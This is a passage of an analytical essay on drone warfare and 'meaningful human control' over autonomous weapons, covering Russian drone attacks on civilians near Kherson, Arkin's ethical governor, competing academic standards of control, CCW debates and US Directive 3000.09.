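That control made attacks on civilians more precise. In January 2025, a 33-year-old man walking in Kherson noticed a drone following him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive that caused five serious injuries to his leg. Some pilots followed cars and released the explosive only when the passengers opened the doors. Others attacked ambulances, including one whose crew was treating a man a drone had just wounded. A mortar crew firing from across the river could have killed these people, but it couldn't have followed one person down a street.

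Most attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the places and times it investigated. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published videos from the drones with taunts and threats. One post warned civilians in a "red zone" that "any movement is a target".

By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians, according to official Ukrainian figures. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians, mainly to spread terror. The channels presumably chose which videos to publish, so we can't use them to estimate what share of Russian drone attacks hit civilians. But the videos are strong evidence that the filmed attacks were deliberate, because they show what the pilots saw before releasing the explosives.

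In October the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, with over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. It found that units under a centralised command used the same methods to drive people from their homes, which is also a crime against humanity. Russia doesn't recognise the Commission and hasn't answered its requests. Russian authorities accuse Ukraine of similar attacks in occupied territory, but the Commission couldn't get access to investigate them.

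Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across Ukraine in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Casualties from all weapons in the Kherson region fell that month to six killed and 105 injured, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire.

### Arkin's case for machines that follow the rules

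If people misread video and sometimes murder civilians on purpose, a machine might do better. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be perfect.

Arkin argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, even if that means being destroyed. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and could report soldiers who commit crimes. He also thought a machine could avoid what he called "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. His example was the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who mistook an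 Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter even though the ship's own system correctly showed it climbing. The term describes the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes equally well.

He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. This undercuts the idea that human judgement is always humane, although the survey measured attitudes rather than how often troops broke the law.

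Arkin also designed software he called an "ethical governor", which would sit between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor would check each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any attack that the rules prohibit or the orders don't specifically call for. If an attack passed, the governor would compare the expected harm to civilians with the military value of the target, look for a less harmful weapon or aiming point, and block the attack if no option was acceptable. Arkin wanted such machines used only in narrow circumstances, and he later supported a moratorium until they could meet this standard.

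### What the replies get right

Critics answer that the governor can apply its rules only to what the sensors recognise. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist whose scale of human control Bode and Watts adapted, has long argued that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters in cluttered places. This objection has weakened since 2010 because recognition software has improved greatly, and it will probably weaken further. But recognition was only part of the problem at Uruzgan, since even a perfect count of the men in the convoy would not have shown why they were travelling.

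People can sometimes judge from context whether to fire. Sharkey tells of American troops who were about to fire on a group of insurgents when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The troops lowered their weapons, took off their helmets and let the funeral pass. The insurgents were probably lawful targets, so no rule required the troops to hold their fire, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing such a rule in advance. But people can also use context as an excuse to fire. The Predator crew saw men praying at dawn, and this misled them.

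Scale is a harder problem, because a machine that errs less often than human crews can still hit more wrong targets if it carries out more attacks. Suppose that human crews attack the wrong target in two cases out of 100 and a machine in only one. If the machine is so cheap and quick that an army carries out 1,000 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from two to ten. Errors may also repeat across machines. If the software mistakes a farmer carrying a pipe for a soldier with a launcher, every drone running it may do the same on the same day, before anyone has studied the first case.

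Arkin's supporters can reply that an army could correct the software on every drone at once, whereas it has to retrain crews one at a time. That is an advantage if the army finds out about the mistake. The army is less likely to find out when a drone explodes without sending back video. Investigators took weeks to explain even the Kabul strike, which happened in front of the world's press.

The Kherson attacks are the hardest case for both sides. They seem to support Arkin, because a machine with his governor would not have bombed an ambulance. But an army decides which rules its machines follow. "Any movement is a target" would be much easier to program than the laws of war, and a drone programmed with it would attack every cyclist in the red zone. Arkin's argument depends on an army that wants to obey the law and fails to, which may describe the Americans in Uruzgan and Kabul but not the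 Russian units at Kherson.

When pilots are human, an order to massacre civilians needs many people to carry it out, and any of them can refuse. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and fleeing villagers and got some of the villagers out. Such refusals may be rare. No public evidence shows how many Russian pilots refused to attack civilians, and many evidently did attack them. Still, a commander who relies on people has to consider that some may refuse. Obedient software removes that risk, because the commander only has to change a setting.

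Nobody has published a field comparison of human crews and autonomous drones against similar targets, so Arkin's central claim remains untested. His governor may be more useful for checking people's decisions than for replacing people. Software that could only delay or block an attack might have detected the child in the Kabul video and forced someone to look again. It would sometimes block an attack on a real enemy, and a crew annoyed by false alarms might switch it off. But its mistakes would mostly be failures to attack, which a cautious army should prefer to wrongful strikes.

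### Someone to answer for the strike

A person at the controls makes it easier to establish who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. McHale could trace what each member of the Predator crew had said and seen, and the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine identified drone operators and commanders behind the attacks along the Dnipro. If software had chosen those targets, commanders could still have been blamed, but no pilot would have been responsible for decisions such as bombing a woman seen walking her dog.

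The people responsible for a strike don't always face consequences. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone for the Kabul strike, and Ethiopia has not publicly identified the crew at Dedebit. Human control may well be necessary to hold anyone accountable for a killing, but it can't guarantee that the killing was lawful. A rule that required only a human decision would have permitted every attack described here, so a useful standard has to cover what the person knows and intends.

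## What does meaningful human control require?

Requiring "meaningful human control" is meant to keep people from starting attacks they don't understand well enough, or can't influence enough, to answer for the result. Deliberate attacks on civilians are a different problem. The Russian pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson had about as much control over their drones as a pilot can have, and the laws of war already forbade what they did. Nearly everyone who uses the term "meaningful human control" agrees that pressing a button isn't sufficient, but they disagree about how much an operator has to know, whether the operator must be able to abort, and whether the person in control has to be an operator at all.

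### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. A minister had told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 pointed out that people set some parameters of every autonomous weapon's mission, so a government could claim "human control" over almost any weapon. The group added "meaningful" to exclude such claims.

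*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits Article 36 with making the phrase “meaningful human control” central to discussion, though it cites someone who had used the phrase about robotic warfare more than ten years earlier. By May 2014, meaningful human control was a major theme of the CCW's meetings in Geneva.

Article 36 wanted people to control each attack, and set three conditions for this. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects of the weapon, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

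An operator who sees only a box around a blurred shape lacks the information needed for meaningful control. A drone that fires unless its supervisor objects within 30 seconds also falls short, because the attack can start while the supervisor does nothing. According to Article 36 (2015), control must at minimum involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

One attack can have several targets. A pilot who sends nine drones at nine trucks in a convoy may be making one decision, and may know enough to make it. If the same pilot sends nine drones to look for trucks across a whole district, each strike could need a new judgment about who is nearby, and the pilot's single order would no longer meet Article 36's standard.

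### How much does an operator need to know?

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person has taken a positive action but knows nothing about the target, so the control is "far from meaningful".

They then looked at how soldiers use existing weapons and concluded that control has three elements. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and the operators are properly trained.

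An FPV pilot who locks on to a truck would have to mark it deliberately and know enough to judge that it is a military truck with no civilians beside it. The pilot would also have to know how the tracker tends to fail, for example when a vehicle passes under trees.

An operator can rely on machines or other people for the information. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and Horowitz and Scharre still count that as control. If a TB2 crew identifies a howitzer and a gun crew fires at the coordinates, each crew is responsible for its own part, though neither should trust the other blindly.

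The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area, notice and react to any change since the attack was planned, have time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have lacked a perfect, up-to-date view of the target since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Since hardly any weapon has met ICRAC's standard, it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

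This is a good argument against requiring an abort command on every weapon. But a thrown rock lands within seconds, whereas a guided drone may fly for 80 seconds after its pilot marks a target, and a Harpy can circle for nine hours. An operator who understands a weapon perfectly can predict how it will react to a radar signal or a truck, but not who will have walked up to the truck by the time the weapon strikes.

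Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a way of making sure that armies follow existing law. The difference would matter if engineers ever built a drone that reliably obeyed the laws of war by itself. A new requirement would make that drone illegal because no person had decided on the attack, whereas nobody would have grounds to object to it if human control were only a way of ensuring compliance.

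### Limits on the weapon, the place and the operator's role

People who can't know exactly what a weapon will hit can still restrict what it might hit. Something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user doesn't choose the specific target, time or place. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes combining three kinds of limit to compensate.

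Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target and where and how long it may search, and can include a way to deactivate it. Limits on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. Limits on human–machine interaction require that someone can supervise the weapon and step in.

Suppose an army wants to send a drone to find and attack tanks in a wood, and a reconnaissance flight has just shown no civilians within three kilometres. If the search lasts 20 minutes, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour would cover only 1.7 kilometres and could not arrive before it ended. If it lasts nine hours, they could walk 45 kilometres, and the reconnaissance would be out of date. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach the wood in under four minutes, so the army would have to limit the search to 20 minutes and also either close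 the road or keep a working data link to the drone.

Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, although they acknowledge that lawyers disagree. From that moment, anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger, even if the drone hasn't detected it yet. The starting point matters because the law requires precautions in each attack. If the attack started only when the drone found a tank, the drone's user could treat the hours of searching as exempt from that requirement.

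Some experts at the workshop behind the study thought better technology would reduce the need for human control. Others thought the law requires human judgement, for example about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that no sensor can supply this. Both groups accepted the three kinds of limit as a minimum. Boulanin and colleagues say the legal test is whether the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and can limit them. They add that ethics may require more, especially when the weapon targets people.

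### Different levels of control for different missions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian academics who wrote their paper for ICRAC, reject a single formula for human control because the right limits for a drone over a city would be absurd for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. In their view, human control has to prevent unlawful attacks, make sure somebody is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. How much control this requires depends on the mission, the place and the weapon.

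The scale is a slightly modified version of Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, which Bode and Watts also adapted. The drone examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Who selects and attacks? | Drone example | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An operator finds a vehicle on video and orders the dive | Yes, by default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Software marks five vehicles and the operator picks one | Yes, by default |
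| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Software picks one truck and waits for a yes | Only as an agreed exception, such as a target known from the planning stage |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | A drone begins its dive unless a supervisor vetoes it | Only as an agreed exception, such as defending an occupied base |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | A Harpy in autonomous mode | No |

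At level 3, an operator approves each target and is therefore "in the loop" by the usual definition, but Amoroso and Tamburrini wouldn't accept this by default. They would allow it if planners had already chosen the target, or if the setting was simple and predictable and a person had confirmed that no civilians were there. They also treat loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons to demand more control, because these make a weapon harder to predict. Many loitering munitions advertised by their makers as "human-in-the-loop" would not meet this standard.

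The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less clear than it seems, though. Software that marks only one truck both suggests and selects a target. An operator choosing among five marked vehicles may never learn about a sixth that the software didn't mark. The levels also describe who does each task, but not how well they do it. Someone who picks a target by hand from two seconds of grainy video has less real control than someone who spends a minute checking the software's choice with a second camera. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this separately, through training and software that gives operators understandable reasons for its suggestions.

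Rules of this kind govern how people use a weapon. In a 2019 statement for ICRAC, Peter Asaro also asked for "control by design", meaning that a weapon should be incapable of operating without meaningful human control. The IAI munition with an optional fully autonomous mode would fail this test even if its owner never used that mode. An FPV drone that crashes when its link fails would pass, but Ukraine and Russia have worked hard to replace such drones.

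### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They apply this idea to a whole system of people, procedures and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

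They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck, but not if children are standing beside it. The system tracks that reason if the attack would stop when children were there and go ahead when they weren't. Either software or an operator with a working abort command could check for children.

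A good result in one strike isn't enough for meaningful human control. A drone that can't detect children can hit a truck without harming any if none happen to be there. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background. Target recognition software could make the same mistake if all its training pictures of military trucks showed them on muddy tracks. It might then work for weeks before mistaking a farmer's truck on a muddy track for a military one.

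The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for it. The classic example is a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but could have decided not to drink or drive. Similarly, an officer who can't stop a drone five minutes after launch may still be responsible for launching it.

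Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject the view, which they attribute to Mark Roorda, that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. A commander would have to know, among other things, whether the drone can follow the law in this particular place, whether anyone can deactivate it, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Even a commander who follows a procedure for considering all this may not understand it.

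A weapon can meet these conditions even when the attack is wrong. The philosophers describe a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

### Who answers when no one chose the target?

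A responsibility gap arises when a weapon causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. In a hypothetical case, a drone built to find tanks attacks a tractor. Its programmers knew that it sometimes confused the two, but assumed that commanders would decide when it was safe to use. The commander accepted responsibility for using it, but had taken only a one-day course and thought the software was much better than it was. The soldier who launched the drone was following orders. No one involved both knew about the danger and felt responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar case as an example of a responsibility gap.

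Criminal law makes the problem worse. As Amoroso and Tamburrini explain, a conviction for an international crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Each person in the chain can point to their own limited role and to the weapon's unpredictable behaviour, so a court may find that no one had the necessary state of mind.

People can still be responsible for an attack when software chooses the target. In the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia, the software reportedly picked the final target, but people had sent the drone towards a petrol station in a city. Whoever chose that destination can be held responsible for the deaths. A responsibility gap is more likely when a weapon does something that its users had no good reason to expect.

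Tracing can close the gap if armies apply it before they use a weapon. In the tractor case, the army would keep the drone on the ground until a commander had learned how often the software mistakes tractors for tanks. Tracing may also help afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check a system in advance and designers a duty to make such checks possible, so investigators could look for whoever skipped the check. But if the army launched the drone when nobody understood it, tracing only explains why the drone was out of control and doesn't make an honest commander culpable.

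Even when tracing works, it establishes only moral responsibility, and the army may still punish nobody, as after the Kabul strike.

Armies could also satisfy the tracing condition only on paper. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation sets out who is accountable for what. Longo calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An army could ask every drone pilot to sign a statement that they understand the software, then give them six seconds to check each target. The army would have a signature, but tracing requires someone who really does understand the software.

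### Five weapons compared

The table applies the accounts to the same weapons to make them easier to compare. It assumes that each weapon works as its maker or user has described, and that the drone in the last row has no data link.

| Weapon | Who chose the target? | What did that person know? | Could they abort? | Who answers for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 bomb | The crew or a commander | What the video showed until release, plus any other intelligence | Freely before release; afterwards only by moving the laser off the target | The crew and whoever ordered the strike |
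| Operator-guided Harop | The operator | What the weapon's camera showed, up to the dive | Yes, while the link works | The operator and the commander |
| Harpy in autonomous mode | The weapon, from radars matching a list that people set | The area and the kinds of radar, but not which radar or who was beside it | No | The commander who set the area, unless the weapon malfunctioned |
| FPV drone after lock | The pilot | What the video showed at the lock, and later if the link held | Only while the link holds, if the system allows it | The pilot for the choice; less clear if the tracker switches to something else |
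| Drone searching an area alone | Software | The area and the kinds of object it would attack | No | The commander in principle, but a gap is most likely here |

Under all the accounts, human control over the TB2 bomb and the guided Harop can be meaningful, provided that the crew can see and learn enough about the target. This condition is important because the crew that bombed the school in Dedebit could have had full control of the aircraft without knowing what it was bombing.

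These standards lead to different conclusions about the FPV drone. Under ICRAC's 2014 standard, the pilot loses meaningful control when the link fails, because the pilot can no longer see changes around the target or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre would probably treat the drone like any other guided missile and ask whether the pilot knew enough when marking the target. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the attack is at level 1 because a person selected the target and started the attack, but no human can act as a fail-safe in the final phase. The tracking condition is also less fully met after the lock, because the drone would not respond if a child walked up to the truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, so they could accept a few seconds of flight in this state but reject 80 seconds.

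They disagree most clearly about the Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule it out at level 5, wherever an army uses it. But a commander who sends one over open sea to hit a warship's radar may know enough to satisfy Horowitz and Scharre. Boulanin and colleagues could accept the same launch if the commander kept the area small and the flight short. The Delft philosophers' view could also allow it, since they think people can gain control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, such as by creating a separate lane for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

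The Harpy would fail nearly all these tests over a town because it can't detect the people around a radar. A flat ban forbids some attacks that seem harmless to civilians, but a case-by-case test relies on a commander at war to judge honestly whether an area is empty.

A drone that searches alone for soldiers or trucks has the Harpy's problems and a much less reliable target profile. Ukraine's "Terminator" test nevertheless poses a difficulty for the tracking condition. Kokhanovskyy said that the people who launched the drones knew everything in the area would be dead. If they wanted that, the drones were tracking their reasons, just as the weapon in the philosophers' example tracked those of a criminal commander. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a robot that decides to attack without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. Which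 conclusion applies to the "Terminator" test depends on whose reasons count as relevant, and the two philosophers accept that people with different values may disagree about that.

### Is the phrase too vague to be useful?

A government can promise meaningful human control without committing itself to much, because there are so many tests to choose from. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that the undefined phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" or, worse, lead to flawed policy. The CCW expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026), but that wording is no more precise.

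Amoroso and Tamburrini defend some of the vagueness of the term "meaningful human control". It let governments discuss what people should do without first agreeing on how to distinguish automation from autonomy. The laws of war already depend on words like "excessive", which have no numerical definition, and armies still write manuals and train lawyers to apply them.

Asking about control can also reveal problems that a definition of autonomy misses. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark notes that adding AI to a few of a weapon's functions may reduce human control to an unacceptable level, even if the weapon is far from fully autonomous. The pilot with ten drones and six seconds for each would be an example. If the pilot approves every strike, no definition of an autonomous weapon covers those drones.

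Earlier work on air defences and loitering munitions raised the worry that armies' habits end up setting the standard for human control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends this worry to targeting software. If Bode is right, states that leave "meaningful human control" undefined are letting the way they use their existing weapons define it. This seems a better reason to settle on specific tests than to abandon the phrase.

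### Can anyone control a weapon that acts at machine speed?

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London doubts that a better definition would help. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an ICRC blog post that doesn't represent the organisation's policy, Schwarz describes three obstacles to such control. People working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning when they ought to deliberate. The software works only with what it can turn into data, which leaves out much of what makes someone a friend or an enemy. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they are fast. Ship defences such as the American Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds, which leaves hardly any time for a person to intervene.

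In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that complex systems shape their users, whereas most accounts treat a weapon as a tool that waits for its user's decision. An operator who spends all day choosing from a computer's list of "objects of interest" may start to value speed and efficiency as the system's designers did, and have less room for doubt or mercy. On this view, adding an approval button doesn't restore control, because the operator who presses it has become part of the system.

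Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armies may need to slow down, designing and using autonomous weapons at human speed. For many drones, this would use little more than some extra battery power or fuel while the operator takes a second look. When seconds matter, as when a missile is approaching a ship, people can still set the defence system's rules, decide when to switch it on, and turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre count this as control, and when they wrote, at least 30 countries had such supervised defences.

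Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the same theory of responsibility as Schwarz but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They think training, institutions and better design could keep people in control of some highly autonomous weapons. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help with quick, careless reasoning, but doubts they can help when not even the engineers can follow the software's calculations. Opinio Juris' *AI and Machine Learning Symposium* (2020) takes a position in between, describing the same limits but allowing that responsible design might, in theory, overcome them one day.

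The objection about speed is weak for a drone watching a road but strong when two armies have equally fast weapons. An army that operates at human speed may lose to one that doesn't, and none of these replies solves that problem unless both sides slow down.

### Does control belong with commanders?

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They say that as robots do more on their own, the human role shifts from controlling to commanding, and a standard written for operators becomes a hindrance.

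Australian military doctrine distinguishes command from control. Command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, along with making decisions and leading. Control is narrower and mostly concerns carrying out orders. Many Western armies also practise "mission command", in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that result.

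A commander might order a group of drones to stop military supplies from crossing a bridge before dawn, and forbid attacks near the village on the far bank. The drones would choose their own routes and targets. One officer could direct many drones this way, and jamming would matter less because the drones would already have their orders.

There is a good case for paying more attention to commanders. With both the Lasar's Group bombers and Lavender, the most important decisions may have come well before the final approval, so a test that covered only the person giving that approval would miss them.

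A commander's decision isn't necessarily a substitute for control during the attack. The Dutch government had earlier defended a similar substitute, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this helps little when a weapon looks for targets that nobody knew about during planning, and that it is especially dangerous among civilians. Grounded Curiosity also argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control in use.

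The comparison with mission command also overlooks how much mission command relies on a subordinate's judgement and legal responsibility. A lieutenant ordered to stop traffic on a bridge knows without being told not to attack a school bus. The lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and can be tried for attacking the bus. A drone may not recognise the bus and can't be tried, so the commander alone has to answer for choices that two people would otherwise have shared. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

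Part of this dispute is about what people want control for. ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* suggests that a minimum of human involvement could be a requirement separate from control over the weapon. A commander whose drones reliably do what they were sent to do arguably has control, even if no person is involved in any particular strike. However reliable the drones become, that won't satisfy someone who believes a human should make every decision to kill.

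## What do law and government policy require?

No treaty in force requires "meaningful human control" over a drone. Drone operators must follow the laws of war, which apply to every weapon, and some governments add their own policies. In Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have debated for more than ten years whether autonomous weapons need new rules.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

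The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Azerbaijan, Israel, Turkey and the United States are not parties to it, but most lawyers treat its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume the person is one, so an operator who sees a man beside a truck needs a reason to think he is a fighter before attacking him. Attackers also may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

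Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for "excessive". Destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town might justify some risk to the house next door, but destroying an empty supply truck in the same place probably wouldn't. The judgment depends on what the attackers could reasonably expect beforehand, so the actual harm to civilians, or the lack of it, doesn't by itself prove whether an attack was lawful.

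Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the situation. A TB2 crew with hours of fuel left can usually take a second look, and the crew that bombed the school in Dedebit could probably have checked it in daylight. An FPV pilot with a draining battery has fewer options.

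### Does the law require a person to judge each attack?

A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that governments in the CCW expert group disagreed in September 2026 about whether the law requires human determination. Israel's delegate said that it does not. In Israel's view, the law prescribes an outcome, an attack that complies with the rules, and a state can achieve this through the weapon's design, mission planning and limits set before launch. Under this reading, a drone that reliably distinguished tanks from tractors could be lawful even if nobody judged its individual attacks.

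The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. But it said that people must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", and that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points. On this reading, a person doesn't have to steer the drone but must know enough about the place and time of the attack to predict and limit what the drone will do.

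Norway's delegate said that a decision before launch is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change and be able to act on their new judgement. Singapore objected to similar wording from Ireland because an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop a missile, which is too little time for anyone to intervene. Norway replied that the wording didn't mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

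Pakistan distinguished between a commander's care in assessing a drone and the ability to control it. A commander may study a drone diligently and conclude in good faith that its attacks will be lawful, yet have no way to stop it if that conclusion is wrong. Pakistan feared that the wording then under discussion could let such a conclusion "become a substitute for the control".

Israel is right that no article of the Protocol requires a person to approve each strike. But proportionality requires comparing a particular harm with a particular advantage, and both depend on when and where the weapon strikes. An operator can make that comparison in advance for anything a drone might hit during 20 minutes over an empty wood, but not during nine hours over an inhabited district. The ICRC's reading seems to fit the existing rules best, because it explains why a mortar bomb can be lawful although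 nobody can recall it, while a drone that searches for hours may not be.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari concentrates on the duty to check targets. He calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The duty is hardest to apply when a weapon has this capacity, because the people who must check the target don't yet know what it is.

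### When the pilot can no longer abort

An FPV pilot might lock on to an army truck from 500 metres, then lose the link to a jammer at 300 metres. Nobody could then call off the attack in the 12 seconds before impact.

Until the lock, the same legal rules apply as in any other attack. The pilot must have good grounds for thinking that the truck is military and that any harm to civilians nearby would not be excessive. A pilot who knows that a jammer may cut the link must also consider what the scene will look like at impact. This is easy on an empty track but harder beside a market, where a pedestrian 17 metres from the truck could reach it in those 12 seconds.

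If a child runs up to the truck after the link fails, the pilot doesn't break the duty to call off the attack, because the pilot can no longer do so. The same is true of a gun crew that has already fired a shell. The attack may still have been unlawful if the danger to civilians was obvious when the pilot locked on, or if the pilot could have waited or used a fibre-optic drone instead. Whether the pilot could have used one depends partly on supply, and Ukrainian units have had far fewer than they wanted.

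Israel and Norway would probably both accept the attack on the empty track. They would be more likely to disagree over a lock on a target in a busy street from 2 kilometres away, followed by up to 80 seconds of flight. Norway's reading suggests that someone should still be able to react to what happens in the street during that time. Israel's reading would allow the attack if earlier measures were enough to make it lawful, though it is hard to see what measures would be enough there.

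If a drone's tracking software switches to a different truck, the main legal question is what the pilot and the commanders knew about the software's reliability. A unit that has seen its drones swerve into the wrong object several times can't claim that the next such error was unforeseeable.

### What does US policy require?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch one. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use.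 Some supervised defences, such as those against incoming missiles, are exempt.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not their sophistication. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and this category includes some fire-and-forget missiles. An FPV drone with terminal guidance would therefore be semi-autonomous even if its pilot can't abort, whereas a Harpy in its autonomous mode would be autonomous even though it picks targets by a simple rule.

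American officials have become less willing to promise a human in the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, contrasts two of their statements. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against small drones said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

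DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of loops and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. He argues that the Pentagon already applies this standard, "albeit in a disjointed form", through checks during a weapon's development and use. He may be right about current practice, but the directive's word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgement. A later administration could decide that very little judgement was appropriate without changing the directive.

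The directive was still the basis of US policy in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) updated its primer. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. The new command suggests that the United States expects to use more of these weapons, but it doesn't by itself change what the directive requires.

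### Should a country under attack be bound first?

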